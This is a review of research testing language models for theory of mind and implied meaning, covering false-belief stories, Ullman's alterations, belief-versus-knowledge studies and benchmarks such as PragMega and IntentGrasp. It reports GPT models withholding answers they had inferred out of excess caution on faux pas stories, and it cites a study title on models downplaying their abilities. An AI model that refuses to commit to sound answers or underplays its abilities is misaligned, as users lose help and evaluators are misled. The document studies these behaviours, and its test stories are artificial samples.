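Psychologists were testing whether people can track one another's beliefs long before language models existed. They told a short story and asked a question about it. Researchers can give a language model the same stories as text, so they have relied heavily on these stories to test machines for theory of mind. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers and finds that most of the work uses false-belief tests and that OpenAI's GPT models dominate it.

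### John, Mark and the cat

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief test in 1983 to find out when children begin to understand other people's beliefs. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe it in *Understanding Large Language Models*, the child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. The object is moved to a second place while that person is away, and the child has to show where the person will look for it.

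In one such story, which researchers later gave to language models, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes home without knowing what happened. Where will he look for the cat?

He will look in the basket. A child who reasons about John's beliefs can get there in four steps.

1. John put the cat in the basket himself, so he believed it was there when he left.
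2. He didn't see Mark move it, and nobody told him.
3. So he still believes that the cat is in the basket, although this is now false.
4. He will look where he believes the cat is, which is no longer where it is.

The test needs John to have a false belief so that a child who keeps track only of the cat will give the wrong answer, "the box". If John had stayed and watched Mark, that answer would be right, and a child could give it just by remembering where the cat was.

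A false-belief story alone can't show whether someone tracks other people's beliefs. One child may say "the basket" because she missed the part about the box, so testers also ask where the cat really is. Another may have noticed that people in these stories always look in the wrong place. She would then give the wrong answer to the true-belief version, in which John watches Mark. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses true-belief stories as a baseline for machines. A model that fails these too probably has trouble following stories in general, so its failures on false-belief stories are weak evidence about its grasp of beliefs.

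The other standard test involves unexpected contents. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. She reads the label, so the right answer is that she believes the bag contains chocolate.

### Kosinski's results and Ullman's alterations

In 2023 Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that GPT models could pass both kinds of test. He had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new stories by hand, so that the models couldn't recite familiar ones. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, note that Kosinski also included control trials to check that the models weren't using simple rules of thumb. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, report that Kosinski compared 11 models and that GPT-4 solved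 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

Other accounts of Kosinski's work give different numbers, apparently because he revised the paper several times. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* reports 90% for GPT-4, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 10% for two older models. The comparisons with children vary even more. *Making sense of transformer success* describes GPT-3.5 as performing like a three-year-old, while the earliest version of Kosinski's paper compared a model also called GPT-3.5 to nine-year-olds.

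Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone designing it, or the tests psychologists had trusted for decades did not measure it. Many researchers disputed this.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) rejected that choice. He took two of Kosinski's stories, which GPT-3.5 had answered correctly with near certainty, and altered them in eight ways. In most of the altered stories, the character no longer had a reason to hold the false belief. GPT-3.5 mostly kept its old answers.

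| Alteration | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
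| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | John thinks the cat is on the first one | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

The model's answers also depended on how Ullman asked. For the transparent bag, it wrongly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", but when the question was what Sam loved eating, it gave "popcorn" a probability of 58%. Ullman first reported that it failed this question too, and later traced that failure to an accidental double space in his text, which had made "chocolate" the more likely answer.

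Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine correctly answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should say it is 99% of the way to knowing multiplication. It has probably memorised the easy answers. This is a fair objection to Kosinski's averages, but a person who has learned to multiply may also get 213 × 261 wrong in her head. To interpret a machine's failure on an altered story, researchers need to know how often people fail on the same story.

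Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people also did worse on altered stories than on the originals, although the models did significantly worse than the people. Before that experiment, researchers had assumed the changes were trivial for anyone with a theory of mind.

### Why GPT-4 failed with a transparent container

Natalie Shapira and colleagues turned Ullman's examples into a more systematic set. When the container was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so something in the stories was leading both models towards the wrong one.

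Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out what it was by adding one missing step of reasoning at a time. In one of their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. She can see the ice cream, so the answer must be ice cream.

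They used 14 such scenarios and asked for each answer 20 times, swapping the food in the container with the one on the label in case one food simply seemed more likely.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
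| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Anna looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| Anna looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

The last two rows are controls. One tests whether the extra sentence helped by putting more words between the label and the question. A sentence of the same length about the label raised GPT-4's score only to 27%. The other tests whether it helped by mentioning that Anna had a mind. Saying that she visualised the contents raised the score only to 56%. GPT-4 evidently needed to be told that she recognised the ice cream.

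These results count against the simplest version of the memory explanation. If GPT-4 had only been matching the story to others it had seen, adding one relevant sentence should not have raised its score from 20% to 90%. Once told that Anna knew what was inside, GPT-4 usually inferred what she must like.

Keller and Eisenmann interpret the errors as gaps in the models' knowledge of the physical world, since a system that has learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag. The third row of the table does not fit this explanation well, because GPT-4 did no better when the story said outright that anyone could see inside the container. The model failed to infer that Anna knew what something was from the fact that she was looking at it, and that inference is arguably part of theory of mind. Ullman points out that young children already understand who can see what. Pi and colleagues similarly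 conclude that the models do more than match patterns but lack the robust ability that people have.

The way the story is written may also explain some of the errors. A misleading label would be one detail among many in a real room, but in a story the narrator has chosen to mention it, so a reader who expects relevance, as Grice said listeners do, will suppose that it matters. Shapira and colleagues suspected that training chatbots to be cooperative makes them pay too much attention to the label. Hu and colleagues give an example from Shapira's own test, in which a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labelled as holding video. An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The correct answer is that she believes him, but the word "confusingly" has already hinted to the reader that somebody will be confused.

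### When a model won't commit itself

A model can also fail because it is too cautious to give the answer it has inferred. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) found an instance of this when it compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on several kinds of test. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, both people and models scored close to the maximum, so the false-belief stories could no longer show any difference between them.

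GPT-4 struggled to recognise faux pas, remarks that hurt or embarrass someone because the speaker doesn't know something. Suppose Tom tells Nora that the vase on her shelf is hideous, not knowing that her sister made it. To recognise the faux pas, a reader has to infer that Tom didn't know, because stories like this rarely say so. A very careful reader could answer that there isn't enough information to tell.

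Strachan and colleagues concluded that caution caused GPT's errors. In follow-up tests, they varied how likely the character was to hold the relevant belief and found that the models had made the inference but avoided committing to it. LLaMA2 had beaten the human participants on the original faux pas stories, but the follow-up suggested that it tended to say that people didn't know things. The speaker was ignorant in every original story, so a model that always said this would be right every time.

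The same score can therefore have different causes, which need different remedies. A developer could fix excessive caution by changing how a model answers, but that wouldn't fix a failure to connect seeing with knowing. For users, a chatbot that says it can't be sure whether Tom knew about the vase is annoying, but one that always assumes ignorance will eventually excuse someone who was cruel on purpose.

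### Passing without tracking beliefs

Passing a test is as hard to interpret as failing one. Hu and colleagues imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, which an animal or child passes by touching a red dot on its own forehead after seeing it in a mirror. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot passes, but this doesn't show that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

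A language model could also pass false-belief tests because the stories, or close variants of them, were in its training text, which researchers call contamination. Such a pass would be equally uninteresting. The classic stories have been in textbooks and papers for decades, and Keller and Eisenmann report criticism of Strachan's results on these grounds. Kosinski's 40 new stories partly addressed the problem, since a model could not have memorised their wording, but it could still have learned the usual plot and ending. GPT-3.5 seems to have relied on the usual ending in the last of Ullman's eight alterations, when it said that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although Mark had put it in the box himself. However, Ullman's text also says that John and Mark don't know what happened while they were away, which could mislead a hurried reader.

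Another way to avoid the problem is to write an entire test from scratch, as was done for ToMBench in 2024. Keller and Eisenmann report that larger models did better on it than smaller ones and that GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task. GPT-4's success on older tests therefore did not come entirely from memory, though memory may have raised its scores.

Contamination can also happen after a test comes out, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". A company learns that its model fails on transparent bags, adds examples with transparent bags to the training data, and the failure disappears. Hu and colleagues compare this to a calculator that only looks up stored answers and has each wrong answer replaced with the correct one. It makes fewer mistakes over time but still can't multiply. People outside the company can't tell whether a model has improved this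 way or more generally, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that are open to inspection and no longer changing.

New stories don't rule out every shortcut. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model can correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there. Swapping the two rooms would expose this shortcut. The wording can also hint at the answer. The word "confusingly", which pointed to the wrong answer in the story about the hard drive, would point to the right one in an ordinary false-belief story.

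Pang and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from research on animals, where scientists have long tried to distinguish theory of mind from simpler kinds of learning. Morgan's Canon is an old rule in that field that researchers should prefer the explanation that credits an animal with the simpler ability. Pang and colleagues don't endorse the rule outright, because it can be a mistake to insist on seeing only simple abilities or only complex ones. They recommend ruling out particular alternatives, such as learned associations, one experiment at a time. Pi's ice cream experiment is a good example of this approach.

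### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement arises because researchers are asking different questions without noticing. Some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it reaches them in the same way. Most of the evidence for theory of mind in language models concerns their answers, while most of the evidence against it comes from altered stories, which are meant to show that the models use a different method. Both sets of findings could be correct, because GPT-4 could match people on ordinary stories without reasoning as they do.

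Hu and colleagues want researchers to study the method a model uses to reach its answers. Otherwise, they argue, testers will have to list every situation in which people use theory of mind, which would be like testing multiplication by trying every possible pair of numbers.

Psychologists disagree about how people work out what others believe and want. People may work backwards from someone's actions, using a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, as the inverse-planning models do. They may imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or they may judge more directly from visible features, like the motion-cue model in the food-truck experiment. A researcher would have to settle how people reason before checking whether GPT-4 reasons the same way.

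A more modest approach doesn't depend on settling it. A tester can change one detail of a story, such as what a character saw or wanted, and check that the answer changes when it should. BigToM, a set of stories that Hu and colleagues recommend, uses changes like these. AGENT, another of their examples, tests whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new situation. A model might learn from scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, and then have to predict whether someone will go through a hole in a barrier or walk around the barrier.

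Hu and colleagues also ask researchers to list whatever else a test requires, such as understanding transparency or remembering a long story, and to measure how people do on the test. But they accept that a stricter standard makes sense for a product that could harm its users. When a chatbot misunderstands a user, it doesn't help the user to know that the chatbot can track beliefs and only misunderstood the word "transparent".

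### When a user says "I believe"

In the stories about Sam and John, a character holds the false belief. A chatbot's own user can also hold one, and the chatbot then has to deal with it in conversation. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) argued in *Belief in the Machine* that researchers had concentrated on complicated questions about theory of mind and neglected the more basic question of whether language models can tell facts, beliefs and knowledge apart.

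The difference between questions about fact, belief and knowledge is easiest to see with a false statement, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The answer to "Is Sydney the capital?" is no. But if Mary has said she believes it is, the answer to "Does Mary believe that Sydney is the capital?" is yes, whatever the real capital is. Knowledge requires both belief and truth, so Mary can't know that Sydney is the capital, even if she is completely certain of it.

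The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the researchers put 13,000 questions to 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. They compared older models with those released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o.

| Measure | Newer models | Older models |
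|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Drop in acknowledging a belief when it was false: "I believe that..." | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Drop in acknowledging a belief when it was false: "Mary believes that..." | 1.6% | 15.5% |

The release doesn't specify whether the drops are in percentage points or relative to the score for true beliefs, but the difference is small if that score is high. For example, if a model acknowledged 95 out of 100 true beliefs, a drop of 34.3% would mean it acknowledged about 61 out of 100 false ones by the first method and about 62 by the second.

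The newer models had almost no trouble with Mary's false beliefs, so they could evidently handle someone believing a falsehood. They did much worse when the user held the same kind of belief. Nature Asia reports that the models tended to correct the user instead of acknowledging the belief. This looks more like a habit of correcting people than an inability to represent beliefs. Developers want chatbots to correct misinformation, and a user's mistake is an obvious place to do it.

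The question itself may encourage the habit. In the simplest version, a user writes, "I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" Hardly anyone would ask this in earnest, since the first sentence already answers it, so a cooperative listener might well assume the user wants to know whether Sydney is the capital. If a model makes the same assumption and replies "No, the capital is Canberra", its reply is wrong as an answer to the literal question but helpful as an answer to the one it inferred.

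Even so, correcting a user's belief about Australia is a separate task from acknowledging that he holds it. Suppose he believes the Australian parliament is in Sydney and plans to visit it, but has not yet booked a flight. Anyone predicting which city he will fly to has to use his belief and predict Sydney. A system that replaces his belief with the fact will predict Canberra, making the same mistake as the child who says that John will look in the box. The system should also correct the user, preferably before he books the flight.

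Nature Asia gives the more serious example of a mental health doctor, who often needs to acknowledge a patient's false belief to diagnose and treat the patient. A good reply can acknowledge that the patient holds the belief and also say that it is false. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* confuses these two tasks when it says that the models "failed to correct" users' false beliefs. The models did correct the beliefs, but they didn't acknowledge that the users held them. A developer who relied on that summary would train a chatbot to correct people more often, which would probably make the problem worse.

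### Listing what every character believes

A model can answer one question about a story correctly and still be wrong about what the characters believe. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) looks for these other errors. In its example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, yet also say that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket, which he can't believe because he missed the move.

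OmniToM therefore requires a model to write out the facts of the story and everything each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In a separate task, the model labels each belief in a list it is given, for instance by whether the belief is true, how the character acquired it and which characters have access to the information. The test uses 895 stories from ToMBench and 22,343 facts and beliefs, about 25 per story.

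The score for the first task combines precision P, the share of the model's list that matches the reference list, with recall R, the share of the reference list that the model found:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

If half of a model's list matched the reference list and it found 80% of the reference items, it would score about 62%. The best model scored roughly the same.

| Model | Listing beliefs (F₁) | Answering ordinary questions | Labelling who has access to information |
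|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.6% | 80.7% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.0% | 54.0% | 71.6% |
| Mistral Large | 53.5% | 73.5% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1% | 71.3% | 67.4% |

Gemma came second of nine models at listing beliefs and last at answering ordinary questions about the same stories. Bawatneh and colleagues also found models that answered every question about a story correctly but said a character knew about something that had happened in his absence. Models were better at extracting facts from a story than at working out which characters believed them. Labelling who had access to information was also among the weaker parts of the second task, and GPT-5, which took only that task, scored 66.9% on it.

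The absolute scores call for some caution because language models did much of the marking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 judged whether a model's beliefs matched them. Against lists that people had written for 21 stories, Claude scored only 72.9%, even with more detailed instructions than the tested models received. So a model could lose points for an answer that differed from Claude's but that a person would have accepted. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a Llama model as the judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points. The ranking stayed much the same, so the comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the 62% figure.

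OmniToM dates from 2026, but the models in it came out in 2024 and 2025. The same is true of *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026), which mainly tested whether models could act so as to give characters particular beliefs. The study also included ordinary questions about computer-generated stories of who is in which room, and a model passed only if it answered every question about a story correctly. GPT-5 passed fewer than 80% of the false-belief items by this standard, so these stories were still not trivial for it.

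Nobody appears to have published a re-run of Ullman's eight stories on models released in 2026. The best evidence on the transparent container is still Pi's study, in which a 2023 version of GPT-4 passed most of the time only when the story said that Anna recognised the ice cream. A current chatbot may well get all eight stories right, but that would no longer prove much, because the stories have been online since February 2023 and developers may have trained models on them. Ullman expected this, and apologised in a footnote for probably making future researchers' work harder. A more informative test would use unpublished alterations and give the same stories to people.

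## Written tests of implied meaning and purpose

The stories about Anna's ice cream and John's cat test whether a reader can work out what a character believes. In other written tests, the reader has to work out what a character means by a remark, or why the character made it. Most of these are multiple-choice, with one answer based on a literal reading of the remark and another that gives what the speaker meant.

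### Four remarks and what lies behind them

In 2023 Jennifer Hu, Sammy Floyd and others used a set of such questions, called PragMega, to compare language models with people. The table gives shortened versions of four examples from *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025).

| Kind | What happens | Literal answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
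| Implicature | A friend asks Jane who she was with last night. Jane says the latte here is unbelievable. | She thinks it is the best latte in town | She doesn't want to talk about the man |
| Indirect request | As Nate is leaving, his wife points at a full bag of rubbish and asks, "Are you going out?" | She wants to know his plans | She wants him to take the rubbish out |
| Irony | Two children are fighting in the back of a car. Their father says how pleasant it is. | He enjoys listening to them fight | He doesn't want to listen to their arguments |
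| Deceit | Henry switches off the television and picks up a textbook. His mother comes in, and he says he has been reading. | He has been reading for some time | He doesn't want to get into trouble for not studying |

Henry's answer is barely a white lie, although PragMega describes its deceits as polite. A clearer example would be Nora telling Tom that she loves his hideous new jumper. The literal answer would be that she likes the jumper, and the intended answer would be that she doesn't want to hurt his feelings.

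Questions about lies test something different from questions about hints. Nate's wife wants him to see what she means. Henry means only what he says, that he has been reading, and his plan fails if his mother sees why he said it. His motive is not part of his meaning by Grice's definition. A single PragMega score combines understanding what people mean with working out what they are hiding, and a model can be much better at one than the other. When Sato and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer without writing out any reasoning, it answered 97% of the questions about deceit correctly but only 69% of those about irony.

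Laura Ruis and colleagues had released a simpler test in 2022. In it, someone answers a question indirectly, and the model decides whether the answer means yes or no. For example, a friend asks a woman if she is coming out, and she mentions how much work she has. Sato and colleagues report that in this early work, models with extra training to follow instructions did better than versions without it. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), a later study of a guessing game, says the early tests showed that large models could score well and, to an extent, made the same mistakes as people. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRAGREST* that people averaged about 86% on both PragMega and the yes-or-no test.

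### Explaining Grice to a language model

Sato and colleagues tried to raise six models' scores on 520 PragMega questions by changing only the prompt. Some prompts summarised Grice's theory or Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory and told the model to reason accordingly. Others only named a theory. To check whether any impressive-sounding theory would help, the researchers also tried graph theory, a branch of mathematics, and an invented theory in which anything said within 50 centimetres of the listener is a command.

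| Prompt | GPT-4o | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 84.2% | 78.1% |
| Think step by step | 87.7% | 77.5% |
| Grice's theory, explained | 94.0% | 87.7% |
| Relevance theory, explained | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Grice's theory, only named | 90.2% | 79.6% |
| Invented theory, only named | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Graph theory, only named | 84.0% | 73.3% |

Sato and colleagues report a gain of "up to 9.6%", which is phi-4's gain in percentage points. Explaining Grice's theory helped all six models, and GPT-4o did better than people when given the explanation. But for phi-4 and GPT-4o, naming a theory that doesn't exist helped about as much as naming Grice's. The invented theory's name includes the word "pragmatic", which may have been enough to steer the models toward non-literal meanings.

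Such a reminder is especially useful on this test. Sato and colleagues left out two of PragMega's seven categories because they don't directly concern non-literal meaning. On the remaining five, a model that always looked for a non-literal meaning would have an advantage, much as LLaMA2 did on the faux pas stories by tending to answer that the speaker didn't know. Outside the test, people often mean their words literally, as when a woman asks her husband whether he is going out because she wants to know.

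Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, designed a test that a model can't pass this way. They keep a sentence the same but change what the characters know, so that the sentence is only sometimes a hint. In one example, a speaker asks, "Can you open the window?" when only the listener knows that the handle is broken. The question is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. In another version, both know that the handle is broken, and each knows that the other knows. Lombardi and Lenci then expect the listener to take the question literally, as asking whether the window will open despite the broken handle.

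Lombardi and Lenci had a model choose what the listener would do next, and they report that it frequently chose actions that didn't fit the characters' beliefs. They tested a small version of GPT-4o in November 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but the same test would still show whether a model treats every "can you" as a request.

### Practising with what the speaker could have said

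Park and colleagues' method, PragReST, trains a model to compare a remark with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. For example, if Jane had been happy to talk about the man, she would have told her friend who he was. The rational speech act model uses the same kind of comparison when it infers "not all" from "some".

The training needs no human labels, because the model produces its own exercises.

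1. The model invents short scenes, each with a question about what someone means and a correct answer. It then rates them, and the researchers discard the lower half. One run produced 6,000 questions and kept 3,000.
2. The model answers these questions with instructions to consider what else the speaker could have said. It also marks its own answers, and the researchers keep those it marks as correct.
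3. The researchers remove the instructions and train the model to produce the same reasoning without them.
4. In a final round of training, the model earns a reward for each new answer that it marks as correct.

Park and colleagues also trained a version that went through the same steps, but with general instructions to think about the speaker's meaning and no mention of alternatives. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. The last test covers words that stand in for something else, as when a waiter says table four wants the bill.

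| Test | Before training | Trained without alternatives | Trained with alternatives | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Yes-or-no replies | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| Stand-in words | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The full method raised scores by 5.5 points on average, and practice without alternatives accounts for 3.0 of those points. Considering alternatives made the clearest difference on stand-in words. On PragMega, it added only 1.2 points, less than half the standard error of the final score, so that gain could easily be due to chance.

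When Park and colleagues had another language model sort the mistakes on PragMega, they found that training had cut overly literal answers from 30 to 15 and missed intentions from 40 to 22. It hadn't reduced the number of inferences that the text didn't support. A chatbot with that weakness would sometimes mistake a simple question for a request.

Models now score so close to people that disputed questions matter more. GPT-4o got one PragMega question wrong with every prompt Sato and colleagues tried. In it, a teacher discusses a new pupil who did badly in her entrance exam and says, "This one is really sharp." The official answer is that he thinks she isn't very clever, but he could have met her and decided that the exam was misleading. Sato and colleagues suspect that some questions like this have no definite answer, and Park and colleagues accept that extra background could justify a different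 reading.

### How far people agree with one another

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, measured how much people disagree about what a chatbot's user wants. They wrote 30 messages, ten for each of three purposes: getting information, getting advice, and expressing a feeling. They classed "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing", for example, as an indirect request for advice. They then gave 51 people a brief definition of each purpose and asked them to sort the messages.

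Two people chosen at random agreed about a message 61% of the time. For the median message, 72% of people chose the most common answer, and for the most disputed one only 43% did. GPT-4o gave the most common answer for 26 of the 30 messages (87%), while participants gave it roughly 70% of the time on average. GPT-3.5 gave it for 10 of the 30, no better than guessing.

Hota and Jokinen then told models the purpose of each message and asked other participants to rate the replies. These replies scored higher for relevance and quality than replies written without that information. Knowing the user's purpose helped the models, but the experiment didn't test whether they could infer it, because the researchers supplied it.

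An answer can also match the majority's and still be wrong about what the speaker meant. *On the Same Wavelength?* avoids this problem with a party game in which the speaker's target is recorded. The speaker sees a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and a secret number on it. She gives a clue, and the listener guesses the number. One speaker with a target of 70 wrote "early winter", and the average guess was 76.3. On a scale from messy food (0) to clean food (100), the clue for a target of 20 was "Big Mac", and the average guess was 25.2.

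The study used 100 such problems and collected 40 human guesses for each. The largest models' guesses were about as close to the target as people's, and the guesses of the best model from each developer typically had a correlation above 0.9 with the average human guess. But models' guesses varied less than people's, so a model can be as accurate as people on average while giving too little weight to the possibility that a speaker meant something else. The researchers chose each problem's clue by trying several on people, which probably made the human guesses more accurate than they would be with ordinary clues.

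The game has a known answer because somebody assigned the speaker her target, but to learn someone's real thoughts, researchers usually have to ask. Psychologists use the term empathic accuracy for how closely an observer's guess about someone's thoughts or feelings matches that person's own account. To measure it for a chatbot, researchers could have users write down what they want before they see a reply, then compare the model's guess with the note. They should also have other people guess from the same messages, because the email experiment showed that the words alone may not be enough for anyone to guess correctly.

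### IntentGrasp's low scores

The models' near-human results on small tests contrast sharply with their results on a much larger test from May 2026. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) combined 49 existing datasets and tested 20 models. The datasets cover flight bookings, bank enquiries, online abuse, maths tutoring, propaganda and the reasons scientists cite one another's papers. For each text, a model chooses the intention behind it from up to ten options, and occasionally more than one is correct.

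The original labels were often too short to make sense outside their own dataset, so Yin and colleagues rewrote about 2,000 of them. The label "uses", for example, became a statement that the writer wants to use data or methods from the cited paper. The wrong options for each text are other labels picked at random from the same dataset.

The full set has 12,909 items and the hard set has 470. Scores are averages of F₁, the measure OmniToM also uses. Picking one option at random would score 15.2%.

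| | Full set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.9% | 4.1% |
| People (estimated) | 81.1% | 83.3% |

To save money, Yin and colleagues ran the commercial models on three samples of 470 items instead of the full set. Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 53% and 60% depending on the sample, so the order of the top few models is uncertain.

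Yin and colleagues report that 17 of the 20 models did worse than guessing on the hard set, but this is largely a result of how they chose the items. They ran 11 open models on the full set, kept the items that all 11 failed, and then removed some from the larger topics. Those 11 models were therefore bound to score close to zero. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, Llama 3 70B's score rose from 0% to between 5% and 6%, so some of the original failures depended on the order of the options. Only the nine commercial models had a fair chance, and three of them beat guessing.

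Six commercial models still did worse than random guessing. Someone guessing at random picks the official answer about one time in seven, however unlikely it looks, but a model that reads the text will avoid that answer whenever another looks better. This happens when an item is misleading or its official answer is wrong.

Choosing items that every model fails tends to collect mistaken labels of this kind. If 2% of the labels in the full set of 12,909 items were mistaken, about 258 items would be affected. A good reader would be marked wrong on nearly all of them, so nearly all would be candidates for the hard set. They would have little effect on scores for the full set but could make up a large part of the 470 hard items. Nobody knows how many mislabeled items the hard set contains, because Yin and colleagues didn't test people on it.

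### Where the human score comes from

They didn't give the other items to people either. The 81.1% is an estimate from figures that the creators of the original datasets published. Only 20 of the 49 datasets have such a figure. Averaging those 20 figures, weighted by number of items, gives 81.1%, so the estimate is based on 5,125 items, about 40% of the full set.

Most of the 20 figures measure how often annotators agreed with one another, and they aren't all comparable. People score 100% by definition on three datasets because experts or trained annotators labelled them. Without these three, the estimate would be about 77%. Other figures probably understate how well people do, because several datasets report agreement corrected for chance, and Yin and colleagues treat the corrected number as a percentage score. In Hota and Jokinen's study, the same answers gave 61% agreement before such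 a correction and only 0.41 after it.

The estimate for the hard set, 83.3%, is even less informative. Yin and colleagues applied each dataset's overall figure to whichever of its items ended up in the hard set, so it doesn't depend on how hard those items are. Taken at face value, it would mean that people find the hard items slightly easier than the rest. Having a few dozen people answer the 470 items would provide a real comparison and show which labels a careful reader rejects.

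The gap of about 20 points on the full set is more believable, though part of it may also reflect an unfair comparison. Annotators often have written guidelines for borderline cases, whereas the models received the rewritten labels without guidelines or examples. Suppose a customer writes to her bank that her new card still hasn't come, and the possible labels include asking about a delivery and reporting a lost card. An annotator could look up the dataset's rule for such messages, which the models were not given.

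### What training on the labels teaches

Yin and colleagues also trained two small models on 262,759 labelled examples from the same datasets. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 38% to 71% on the full set and from 4% to 33% on the hard set, well above every commercial model. The training may have made it better at inferring intentions or taught it how each dataset's annotators use their labels.

One of their experiments helps tell these apart. They trained the model on 11 of the 12 topics and tested it on the one left out. If training had improved a general ability to infer intentions, most of the gain should have carried over to the new topic.

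| Topic (full set) | Before training | Trained on the other topics | Trained on all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 53.6% | 77.8% | 86.9% |
| Daily life | 50.3% | 55.1% | 87.7% |
| Coronavirus pandemic | 37.7% | 53.1% | 72.3% |
| Maths teaching | 20.4% | 33.4% | 39.2% |
| Academic writing | 23.9% | 24.6% | 54.4% |
| Empathetic responses | 18.5% | 19.4% | 68.8% |
| Average of all 12 topics | 31.4% | 37.6% | 57.5% |

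On average, the model gained 26 points when its training included the topic and 6 when it didn't. For empathetic responses, it gained 50 points with the topic in training and 1 without it. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning the labels of particular datasets.

Some of the improvement carried over to topics the model had not trained on. The biggest such gain was for general questions, but one of the two datasets there also covers daily life, which the model had trained on. The 13-point gain for maths teaching is stronger evidence, since tutoring has little in common with training topics such as booking flights. Still, the model may have learned more about handling this kind of multiple-choice question than about tutors.

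Yin and colleagues describe the results on unseen topics as strong evidence that the training generalises. The gains look larger on the hard set, where Qwen3-4B's average score across the 12 topics rose from about 4% to 12% when the tested topic was left out of training, but 12% is still below the guessing rate. The hard set consists of items that this model and ten others had failed, so almost any change that made the model answer differently would have moved its score towards that rate.

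Learning a dataset's labels can still be worthwhile. A bank that sorts messages into 77 categories wants a system that follows them, and the trained model is better for that. The same training wouldn't necessarily help a personal assistant whose owner has never heard of the categories.

### An annotator's label and a speaker's intention

What makes a label correct depends on where the label came from. The father in the PragMega story is fictional, so the story's writer can decide that he was being ironic. The only question is whether the story gives readers enough evidence to recognize the irony.

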